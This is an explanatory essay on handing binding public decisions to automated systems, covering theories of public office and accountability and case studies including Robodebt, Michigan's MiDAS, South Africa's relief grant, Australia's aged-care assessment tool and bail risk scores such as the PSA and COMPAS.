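# Delegating binding public decisions to AI systems, and the limits of accountability

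## Public office, binding decisions and what accountability requires

In public administration, delegation is the lawful transfer of a power to decide from the body that holds it to someone or something else. Ministers delegate to civil servants, and for several decades governments have also given parts of the work to software. Automated systems now calculate benefits, score defendants for judges and select tax returns for audit. Some apply rules written by programmers, others learn patterns from past cases, and the newest produce fluent text. Lawyers, political theorists and computer scientists disagree about how far this should go, largely because officials hold public power on conditions. A law must give them the power, they must give reasons for how they use it, other people can question them, and they can lose it. It is not obvious how a computer program could meet these conditions,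 or whether it needs to.

### A refused claim

Suppose a man in Britain claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and gets a letter refusing his claim on the ground that his savings are above the limit. He thinks the savings figure is wrong, and he wants to know who decided, by what right, and who has to explain the decision to him.

In law the decision belongs to the Secretary of State, the minister at the head of the department, who has almost certainly never heard of the person it affects. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, it may be made by an officer acting with the minister's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A contractor allowed to make the decision may also have its own computer make it. *Good decision-making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that this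 section presumes a human is responsible for running the computer, and that Parliament passed it long before large language models existed.

The department, however, insists that it makes no automated decisions, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. On the department's account, automation replaces only rules-based processing steps, and the Secretary of State still makes the decisions. JUSTICE was not persuaded that this kept claimants safe. It found that automation led to significant errors in many cases, and that outsiders could not easily see why. The department's distinction is also weaker than it appears, because if a program compares the man's savings with the limit and the result settles his claim, nobody has anything left to decide.

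The man can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look again at its decision, and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears benefit cases. Under DWP guidance, only "outcome decisions" carry this right of appeal, so he can appeal against the refusal but not against the savings figure alone. An automated step in the middle of a claim therefore comes before a tribunal only if somebody contests the end result.

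### Binding decisions and public offices

The refusal is a binding decision, meaning an official act that changes someone's legal rights or duties and stands until the authority withdraws it or a court or tribunal sets it aside. Section 17 of the *Social Security Act 1998* makes benefit decisions "final", subject to revision and appeal as the law provides. Even if the savings figure is wrong, the man goes without the money until somebody changes the decision, and in practice he has to start that process.

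Some governments regulate a wider class of acts. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its examples include launching an investigation into someone's conduct. An investigation can seriously harm the person, but it does not change their rights, so it is not a binding decision in the narrower sense.

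A public office is a position created by law whose holder exercises defined powers on behalf of the public and not in their own right. English judges had to define an office to settle how office holders are taxed. HMRC's *Employment Status Manual*, the British tax authority's internal guidance, collects their answers. One judge described a position that exists independently of the person who fills it. Under Lord Wilberforce's later test, a person can be appointed to the post, can vacate it, and can have a successor.

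American courts put more weight on power. A New Mexico opinion on NMOneSource adopts a test from Montana under which a public office must come from the constitution or a statute, carry a delegated share of the state's sovereign power for the public's benefit, and have some permanence, and its holder must act independently. The UNC School of Government's *What's a Public Office* adds that a public job alone does not make someone a public officer, and that courts look for responsibility and discretion. Discretion is the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances of a case. A clerk who checks whether someone's savings exceed a limit has almost none, while a sentencing judge has a lot. A government therefore hands over much less of the discretion that marks a public office when it automates the clerk's check than when it automates sentencing.

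Max Weber gave the classic account of how an office's power is separated from the person who holds it. Weber (1947) argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that people in a modern state who obey an official owe that obedience to an impersonal legal order rather than to the individual, and only within the area of competence that the order defines. The official does not own the position and must account for any use of the organisation's money and equipment. Decisions are recorded in writing, each lower office is supervised by a higher one, and people with a grievance can appeal to the higher office. Weber's *Bureaucracy* adds that an established office tends to continue under a new holder.

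Software easily meets some of Weber's requirements for bureaucracy. It has no private property to keep separate from public property, and it applies rules consistently, which suits the precision and calculable results for which Weber rated bureaucracy above every other form of administration. But much of his scheme exists to restrain and motivate officials who have lives outside the job. Salary, the prospect of promotion and "strict and systematic discipline" work on people because they have something to gain or lose. Software does not, so these measures have no effect on it.

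More recent philosophy starts from the relations among office-holders. Ceva and Ferretti (2021), in *Upholding public institutions in the midst of conflicts*, treat an office as a role with rights and duties, governed by a mandate that sets out what its power is for. Their term "office accountability" means that holders must be able to show that the aims they pursue with this power fit the mandate. They owe this to courts and citizens, and also to one another, because each official's work depends on the others having done theirs. In their example, an official in charge of reconstruction funds writes an assessment favouring a contractor in return for a share of the money. Colleagues who approve the assessment in good faith are not corrupt, but they all fail in their duty to give the contract to the most efficient bidder. They would fail in the same way if a computer program had produced the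 faulty assessment by mistake.

El-Wakil's *Duty of Office Accountability and Democratic Power*, a reply to their wider work, objects that this approach works well where a mandate is clear, but less clearly where it is not. An office can serve several purposes at once, and the understanding of those purposes can change. This is difficult for human officials too, but they can argue about the purposes as they go, while a programmer has to settle on one interpretation before the first case arrives.

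### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common one, in which "accountability" often means little more than good government. Bovens compares the word in that broader use to a dustbin full of good intentions.

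Bovens divides the process into information, questioning and judgment, and the refused claim passes through each stage. The department first tells the tribunal what it did and on what evidence. The panel then asks where the savings figure came from and whether anyone checked it. Finally, the panel gives its judgment, and the department may face consequences, in this case having its decision overturned. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend what the actor has done as a consequence, alongside fines, disciplinary measures and forced resignations.

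Scholars disagree about whether that last stage belongs in the definition. Some call a relationship accountable once there has been reporting and debate. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it an actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because ombudsmen often have no formal power to punish but can still obtain redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister.

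The definition excludes transparency and control, which people commonly offer in place of accountability. An agency that publishes its source code makes accountability easier, but it has not given an account until some forum examines the code and can demand an answer. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and incentives that work without any explanation to a forum. An agency may have complete control over a program, and even be able to rewrite it overnight, without the program having accounted to anyone.

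Answerability is the part of accountability that requires people to explain and defend their conduct when asked. Bovens connects it with the questioning stage, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* connects it with the initial duty to give reasons. The broader sense, covering both, is more useful here because a prepared statement is inadequate if nobody can challenge it.

A public body usually faces several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums (voters, parliaments), legal ones (courts), administrative ones (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional ones (professional associations) and social ones (interest groups, citizens). Political accountability follows a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each gives an account to whoever delegated to them. Representatives and ministers are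 therefore both actors, who give accounts, and forums, which receive them. The civil servant who carries out the policy gives an account but receives none. If a program takes over that work, someone else has to give the first account in the chain.

Forums have trouble identifying who is responsible for a decision even without computers, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Policies pass through many committees and desks, and people leave before the results of their ideas appear, so an agency's conduct results from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, hold the person at the top to account, treat every member as liable, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the individual approach is morally the most adequate, but it requires the most knowledge of who did what, and automation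 adds designers, suppliers and data providers to the people whose contributions must be judged.

### Four properties of an office-holder

These accounts of office and accountability give four properties that people expect of anyone who makes binding decisions for the public. Authority conferred by law keeps public power within limits that the public's representatives have set. Giving reasons lets the person affected see whether the decision was lawful and find something specific to contest. Answerability means that someone must defend the decision against questions they did not choose. Removability means that someone entitled to do so can remove the decision-maker from office, so the public can take power back from a holder who abuses it or cannot do the job.

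The properties support one another. Reasons give a forum something to question, and removal is among the consequences it may impose or set in motion. The properties also come in degrees. Judges, for example, commonly have rights to their office that make them hard to dismiss. Weber explained that such rights protect independent conduct and do not make the post the judge's property. So a system that was not fully removable would not fail for that reason alone, and one would have to ask what the limits on its removal protected.

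### What a system does in a decision

Much depends on where in the process the software is used. A deciding system's output is the decision, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically. An advising system informs an official's decision, as when a judge sees a risk score before sentencing. A selecting system picks whom officials will investigate, such as which taxpayers they will audit.

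The Canadian rules cover all of these roles, including systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation but leave the final decision to the officer. They exclude systems that merely apply criteria fixed in legislation, such as a minimum age of 18, because no judgement is involved. The difference can be small. A program that compared the disputed savings of the man in the earlier example with a statutory limit would probably fall outside the rules, but one that worked out his savings by matching records from several sources, and presented the result to an officer, would fall within them. The mistake is more likely to occur in that matching.

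### Rules, statistical models and language models

Systems with the same role can use different technology. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note that a system which "suggests" might produce a single number or several paragraphs of text, with very different implications for the official who receives it. They also examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government. In 31% of the papers, the researchers motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, and in 41% they drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Claims about "AI in government" therefore deserve some suspicion.

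The oldest kind is a set of fixed rules in code. Programmers turn the law into instructions, such as refusing a benefit if the applicant's savings exceed the limit. American states run benefit platforms like this, including Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN. An expert can in principle trace any result back to the rule that produced it. Failures usually occur because somebody has coded the law incorrectly or slipped a change of policy into the software. Thousands of rules can also interact in ways too complex for anyone to keep track of. Even a readable rule can discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

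Developers build a statistical model from records of past cases with known outcomes. A procedure finds the combination of factors that best predicts those outcomes, and the model applies this learned rule to new people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and combines the results into a probability, and auditors can read the weights. Even experts cannot usefully read the rule learned by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) or a neural network, so they have to test the model on different cases and observe the results.

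Both sorts of model carry forward whatever was in the records, including past unfairness. Both also make predictions, but the legal question may not be about prediction. The fact that families with similar records often came to the authorities' attention later is evidence about risk, but it does not establish what happened in this family.

A large language model is also a statistical model, but its developers train it on a vast body of general text to predict what comes next, and users direct it to particular tasks in ordinary language. An outside company usually trains the model, so the agency controls neither the data nor the design, and may be tempted to trust the company's general test results instead of running its own tests. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to help business owners with local regulations, gave answers that would have led them to break the law, including that employers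 could take a cut of their workers' tips. Those answers were only advice, but the same error in a system that issued penalties would have been a binding decision.

When asked why it refused a claim, a language model can produce a courteous, well-organised explanation, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect what actually led to the refusal. If a system applies fixed rules, an official can check the stated reason against the code, whereas a language model's stated reason is just more output from the same model.

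Developers now also build agents, which are language models connected to other software so they can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that a language model can gather information from across the state's databases to handle a citizen's query. Checking such a system's individual outputs afterwards may miss the decisive step, so officials need to be able to watch and interrupt it while it runs.

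## Systems that decide: automated welfare determinations

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and raise a debt if the result did not match the benefits they had received. This was simple arithmetic, not artificial intelligence in the modern sense. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, later examined the scheme in detail, and Robodebt has become the standard example of an automated decision system that went wrong. Michigan and South Africa have had similar problems. Since November 2025, Australia has also used a new automated system to allocate care to older people, and many of the arguments about Robodebt have started again.

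### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, while employers reported yearly totals to the tax office. Centrelink had compared the two sets of figures for years. Staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records, but this took time, so they followed up only a small share.

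Under Robodebt, software made the comparison and sent the person a letter asking them to confirm the tax office's figure or correct it online. If they did not reply, or could not document what they had earned and when, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned that average. Any amount paid above the recalculated benefit became a debt. Staff largely stopped asking employers for records, although the law still allowed them to. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from a job they had left years before.

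Averaging income over the year could create a debt that the person does not owe. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit, with no income, for the other 13. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. Based on the average, each payment should have been A$425 lower (half of A$850), which makes a debt of A$5,525 over 13 payments. The person actually owes nothing, because they had no income in any fortnight for which they claimed.

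Averaging can produce a false debt even for someone who claims all year. Suppose the full benefit is A$550, so payments stop once earnings reach A$1,250 a fortnight. The same worker correctly receives nothing in the working fortnights and A$550 in each of the others, for a total of A$7,150. On an average income of A$1,000 they would be entitled to A$125 in all 26 fortnights, or A$3,250, and the software would report a debt of A$3,900. Under these rules averaging is reliable only for people who claimed throughout the year and whose earnings always stayed between A$150 and A$1,250, because only in that range does each extra dollar reduce the benefit by the same amount. Someone with a steady part-time job fits that description, but unemployment benefit exists largely for people who move in and out of work, and they do not.

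### Four years of unlawful debts

The scheme had no legal basis. A person owed a debt only if Centrelink had overpaid them in particular fortnights, and an annual average is not evidence of what anyone earned in a given fortnight. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing it.

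Rulings in individual cases did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher forum, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning that someone with the same kind of debt had won.

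In November 2019, after a recipient named Deanna Amato had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government conceded that the debt had no valid basis. According to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, the Commonwealth had asserted at least A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Some people paid because they believed the letter or could not find their payslips, while others had the money taken from a tax refund before they had done anything.

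The Royal Commission, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from two mothers whose sons died by suicide after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Holmes traced how the 2014 legal advice stopped being mentioned as the proposal went to ministers. She also referred a number of people to other bodies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concerns six of them.

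The software was partly incidental, since officials chose the method, other officials had told them it was unlawful, and a clerk with a calculator could have raised the same false debt. But a clerk raising debts one at a time would have met some of the recipients, or at least read their files, and could not have got through hundreds of thousands of cases. With the software running, each additional debt cost the agency almost nothing, while contesting it took the recipient days of work.

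### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan had already used a similar shortcut to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013, and until August 2015 it issued fraud determinations against people who had claimed unemployment benefit, many of them without any staff involvement. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. For example, someone who earned US$6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned US$500 every week, including the weeks for which they had truthfully reported no earnings.

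The software then sent the person multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally given false information, often to an online account they had stopped checking once their claim ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. This is a worse inference than anything in Robodebt, because fraud requires intent, and silence from somebody who may never have seen the question is very poor evidence of intent. The penalties were also heavier. The state could demand up to four times the disputed benefit on top of repayment, with interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

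When the state reviewed 22,427 fraud determinations that MiDAS had made on its own, it found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93 per cent. It also reviewed cases in which staff had taken some part, and around 44 per cent of those fraud findings were wrong too. The gap suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but it does not show how many, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the error rate was too high for their involvement to count as a reliable safeguard.

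### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in 2020 as a pandemic measure and pays a monthly sum, R370 in 2025, to working-age adults with almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency checks each online application against government databases and bank records, and rejects anyone who received more than R624 that month. The regulations defined income so widely that it could include a loan from a neighbour or a one-off gift from a relative. If a sister sends R700 towards a funeral, that money can disqualify the recipient from the grant for the month.

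Applicants who failed the first check could appeal, but they could not submit new evidence. The appeal body looked at the same records, so it could not find out that the R700 was for a funeral. An appeal of this kind can catch processing errors, but not the misinterpretation of data that people were complaining about.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held much of this unconstitutional, in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance. The court objected to the online-only application, the reliance on database and bank checks, the wide definition of income and the bar on new evidence. The ministers responsible sought leave to appeal, which ordinarily suspends an order until the courts have dealt with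 it, so the ruling did not by itself lead to any payments.

South Africa's checks had a different legal fault from Robodebt's. Australia's software departed from the legislation it was supposed to apply, and several lawyers found the discrepancy by comparing the two. South Africa's checks followed regulations that a minister had properly made, but the regulations themselves breached the constitution, so testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the fault.

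### An assessment that assessors cannot change

The Australian aged-care system is the hardest of these cases to judge, because nobody has shown that its results are generally wrong. An older person who wants government-funded help at home first meets an assessor, who fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It covers the person's health and daily life, such as how well they walk, wash and remember things, and what help they already have from family. Two separate algorithms then process the answers, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). One assigns a funding classification, which determines how much care the government will pay for. The other determines how long the person waits by assigning a priority category for Support at Home, the national home-care programme.

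The Australian National Audit Office, in *Aged care single assessment system*, describes the assessment tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it relies on older technology, like the benefit platforms that run on fixed rules in code, and does not learn from past cases. The assessor's position is unusual, because assessors supply the answers but must accept the tool's result. Until 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, they could replace that result with a different decision if they thought it was wrong.

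Only two months earlier, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had used one man's complaint to argue that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

The source of the ban was also unclear. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) described looking up the official user guide for assessors, which states on page 37 that they cannot override the classification and cites rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules. That rule does not mention overriding. Scarr sat on the committee that scrutinised the rules and recalled no suggestion that guidelines would forbid the practice. The Ombudsman later concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Scarr and the Ombudsman can both be right, because officials have only the powers that the law gives them. Parliament could therefore end the override by leaving it out of the new legislation,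 without voting on an explicit ban. If so, a large change in who decides got much less debate than it deserved.

An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, gave a technical reason to expect mistakes from the IAT: it combines 11 validated instruments, each with an inherent error rate, and the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57 per cent of assessments (0.95 to the power of 11). This illustrative calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since errors can cancel out and a small one matters only if it moves somebody across a boundary between classes. The commentary's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the integrated assessment predicts the services people turn out to need, so it is difficult to say how good the algorithm is.

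### Complaints, reviews and a vote in the Senate

Complaints began within months. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) described people in their nineties facing a year's wait, and a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait the tool had assigned him. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that the provider association Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers have a financial interest in the outcomes because they earn more when their clients get higher classifications, and even if every example was a genuine error, 150 would be a small share of hundreds of thousands of assessments. Still, the cases show that assessors and providers were seeing results they thought indefensible and could not correct.

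Figures on formal reviews support the same conclusion. According to Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review usually have a reason to, so the error rate across all assessments is almost certainly far lower. But nearly as many people withdrew as got a ruling, and the figures do not show whether they had obtained what they wanted or given up.

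The department explained wrong results by saying that assessors had entered the wrong answers. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* was scathing about this, as was the independent MP Monique Ryan, who thought the department had "missed the point". Some wrong results surely do come from wrong inputs, but as a general defence the argument is circular. It assumes that correct answers always yield a correct classification, so every error must lie in the answers and no complaint could count as evidence against the scoring.

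In June 2026 the government changed how assessors could correct errors in funding assessments, but HelloCare judged the change insufficient. On 2 July the Senate went further and passed a bill to restore the override, despite the government's opposition. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill. In *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Greens accused the algorithm's operators of consistently underassessing people, including some with motor neurone disease. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the Labor government has a majority. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised that the government would develop its own form of oversight during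 the winter.

As Aged Care Insite described the bill, assessors could have overturned a result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority, but they could not have lowered a result that was too generous. Neither side dwelt on this limit. It is understandable given who was complaining, but it means overrides could only have increased spending or lengthened the queue for everybody else.

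### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened a formal investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), arguing that automated decisions affecting people's access to care and its cost need scrutiny. In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. According to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), the department had also introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, produced unfair outcomes and undermined public confidence in aged care.

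Two of the findings concern recommendations made by the Robodebt Royal Commission. The Commission had recommended that people affected by automated decisions should have plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. More than three years later, the Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither recommendation.

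The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box" without more transparency. The phrase usually describes systems such as neural networks, but the IAT runs on written rules and was opaque only because the department had not published them. On 6 October, three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but the important test is whether outside experts can use the information to reproduce an assessment, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether they could.

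The Ombudsman did not examine the algorithm's clinical accuracy or estimate its error rate, an important limit that EconoTimes reported but much of the political argument has ignored. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns how the department introduced, explained and supervised the tool. It is compatible with a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time or 70 per cent of the time. Aged Care Guide reported that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. The comparison is fair with respect to the assessor's powerlessness, but it goes beyond the evidence on accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows that Robodebt's averaging method produces false debts, and nobody has yet shown anything comparable about the IAT.

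### The department's defence

The department's main argument is about fairness between applicants. Funds for aged care are limited, so a higher classification for one person leaves less for others, and a standard tool allocates the money consistently. The argument is serious because assessors differ in temperament and experience, and under the old arrangements an older person's package could depend partly on which assessor visited. A woman with a persistent daughter might also get a better result than a woman with no family.

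But the tool is consistent only in how it processes the answers entered. Two assessors can still disagree about whether a man "needs some help" with showering, and their different answers will carry through to his funding. Removing the override may also have shifted some discretion into the answers, since an assessor who expects too low a result can still answer generously. That would be worse than an open override, which at least leaves a record of who changed what and why.

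On accuracy, the department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm. But officials told Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question departments, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, according to Aged Care Guide. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because trialling the questions shows whether assessors can use them, but not whether the scoring turns the answers into the right level of care. The Ombudsman added that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. None of them tested the arrangement that took effect in November 2025, with the current algorithm and no override.

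Rae's defence on television after the report rested largely on speed. Rae put the current median wait for an assessment at less than a month and contrasted it with waits of up to ten months before the change, but this compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits then. The audit office's figures give a better starting point. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait, excluding assessments in hospital, was 53.5 days. An average is not directly comparable with a median, but the wait appears to have roughly halved rather than fallen tenfold. That is still valuable to a frail person living alone, and any proposal to restore discretion has to preserve that improvement, but shorter waits are not evidence that the classifications are right.

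Rae also maintained that there had "always been human oversight", since a person carries out every assessment. But the assessor's role is to collect information, and oversight in any useful sense includes being able to do something about a bad result.

### Escalation in place of override

The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, and the government accepted six. The most significant called for legislation to let assessment delegates, the officials who formally make the decision, replace the tool's result with a different decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation. Rae said that the department had accepted the outstanding recommendations "at least in principle", but noting a recommendation does not clearly mean accepting it.

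The government instead offers an escalation pathway, which Parliament passed in October 2026 and which is due to start on 11 January 2027. It is for people whose complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess. The assessor advises that the IAT is unsuitable, and if a departmental delegate agrees, the person gets what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". Rae rightly described escalation and override as "importantly different". To use the pathway, an assessor has to argue that the tool does not suit the person, whereas an override would require only that the result was wrong. For example, an 88-year-old woman with arthritis and failing eyesight might get a classification that her assessor thinks absurdly low. The questionnaire covers both conditions, so the pathway may do nothing for her. The interviewer, Patricia Karvelas, made much the same point to the minister, saying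 that the potential for flaws remains if the pathway does not cover everyone.

A Senate committee returned to the subject in an interim report in November, calling for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. According to Yesil's summary in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil, a medical doctor, cautions that letting clinicians correct results does not fix the scoring that produced them, a point that supporters of the override tend to skip. For example, if the rules systematically underrate dementia, an override will help only those patients whose assessors notice the error and are willing to do the paperwork.

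### One rule, many appeals

A tired or careless official makes different mistakes in different files, and a successful appeal can correct each one, but a mistake in a coded rule recurs in every case with the same facts. In Australia, Michigan and South Africa, agencies applied a faulty rule to everybody, while the ordinary remedy was for each person to contest their own result, usually without knowing that thousands of others had the same complaint.

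Individual appeals can leave most of the harm from an automated system uncorrected. Suppose a faulty rule harms 100,000 people, one in 50 of them appeals, and every appeal succeeds. The tribunals have corrected every case brought to them, but 98,000 people are still worse off than they should be under the law. If the agency has made a million decisions, its managers will see that appeals overturned 0.2 per cent of them and may well take this as proof that the system works. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be those hit hardest, because an appeal takes records, time and some confidence with official letters. People sent Robodebt notices needed old payslips, those accused in Michigan needed to have seen the accusation, and applicants for aged care are old and need help.

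An agency can also lose individual cases without changing its practice. The Australian government accepted defeat in Carney's cases but kept sending the letters, because a ruling about one person's debt did not oblige it to reconsider anyone else's. The scheme ended after a case challenged the method itself, in a court whose conclusion the government could not confine to a single debt.

Uniform errors are easier to correct, which is a fair argument for automation. If a hundred officials each misjudge cases in their own way, the agency has to reopen every file, but if one rule is to blame, it can search for every decision that depended on that rule. Australia did this when it refunded the averaged debts, as did Michigan when it reviewed its fraud findings. But somebody first has to establish that the rule is wrong, and individual appeals do that slowly. The government has announced an independent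 review of the aged-care tool's classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. Rae expected about half a million assessments in 2026, before that report is due.

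## Systems that advise: risk scores in bail and sentencing

American judges can ignore a risk score, whereas Australia's aged-care assessors must accept the result of the questionnaire they fill in. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date, based on what happened to earlier defendants with similar records. Judges see these scores at sentencing and at bail hearings, where they decide whether a defendant can go home to wait for trial and on what conditions. The decision is legally the judge's in both settings. The score's effect on that decision is harder to establish, but researchers have now measured it in several places.

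### How a risk score is built

Most risk scores come from simple statistical models that use past cases to set a weight for each fact about a defendant, such as age or previous convictions. The software adds up the weighted facts for a new defendant and uses cut-offs to place the total in a band, such as low, medium or high.

Risk scores usually predict rearrest, because records don't show who committed the crimes that police never solved. Suppose that 40% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and that police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one and half in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 20%. A model trained on arrests will predict this difference correctly, but a judge who takes "risk" to mean risk of crime will wrongly conclude that defendants from the first neighbourhood are more likely to reoffend. Testing the model on later arrests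 would not expose the problem, because those arrests would reflect the same difference in policing.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the simplest of these tools. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation, created it for bail hearings, and an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts adopt it. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, all drawn from the defendant's age, current charge and court record. Different combinations of these factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. For the arrest score, being under 23 adds two points, a pending charge adds three and a previous misdemeanour conviction adds one. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one such conviction has six points, which the published table converts to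 a score of 4. A 23-year-old with the same record has four points and a score of 3.

Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff complete the PSA from official records alone and may not use anything the defendant tells them. This makes the tool cheap to run, and two clerks scoring the same defendant should get the same result. The drawback is that the reason for a missed hearing mostly doesn't affect the score. A missed hearing counts even if the prosecution later failed, though not if the defendant was in jail at the time.

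According to APPR, the developers had 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the rest the person had been detained or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to court. The developers therefore built the model from cases in which judges had thought the person safe enough to release, and its predictions about other people are partly guesswork.

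COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, requires much more information. It combines criminal records with an interview, and its pretrial scale uses employment, drug history and time spent in the neighbourhood, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software calculates the score for violent reoffending by multiplying each of five items by a weight and adding the results. The guide does not give the weights. A history of violence, a history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with work or education raise the score, while a higher current age and a higher age at first arrest lower it.

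Age can outweigh a violent record. The guide describes a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, with five arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences. He scores a low 3 out of 10, but would score a high 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. A young unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record on supervision can score high without ever having been charged with a violent offence.

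The scores from 1 to 10 are ranks. An 8 means that the person's total falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of a comparison group, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The agency that buys the software chooses the group, so the same man might rank high among people on probation and in the middle among prisoners. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

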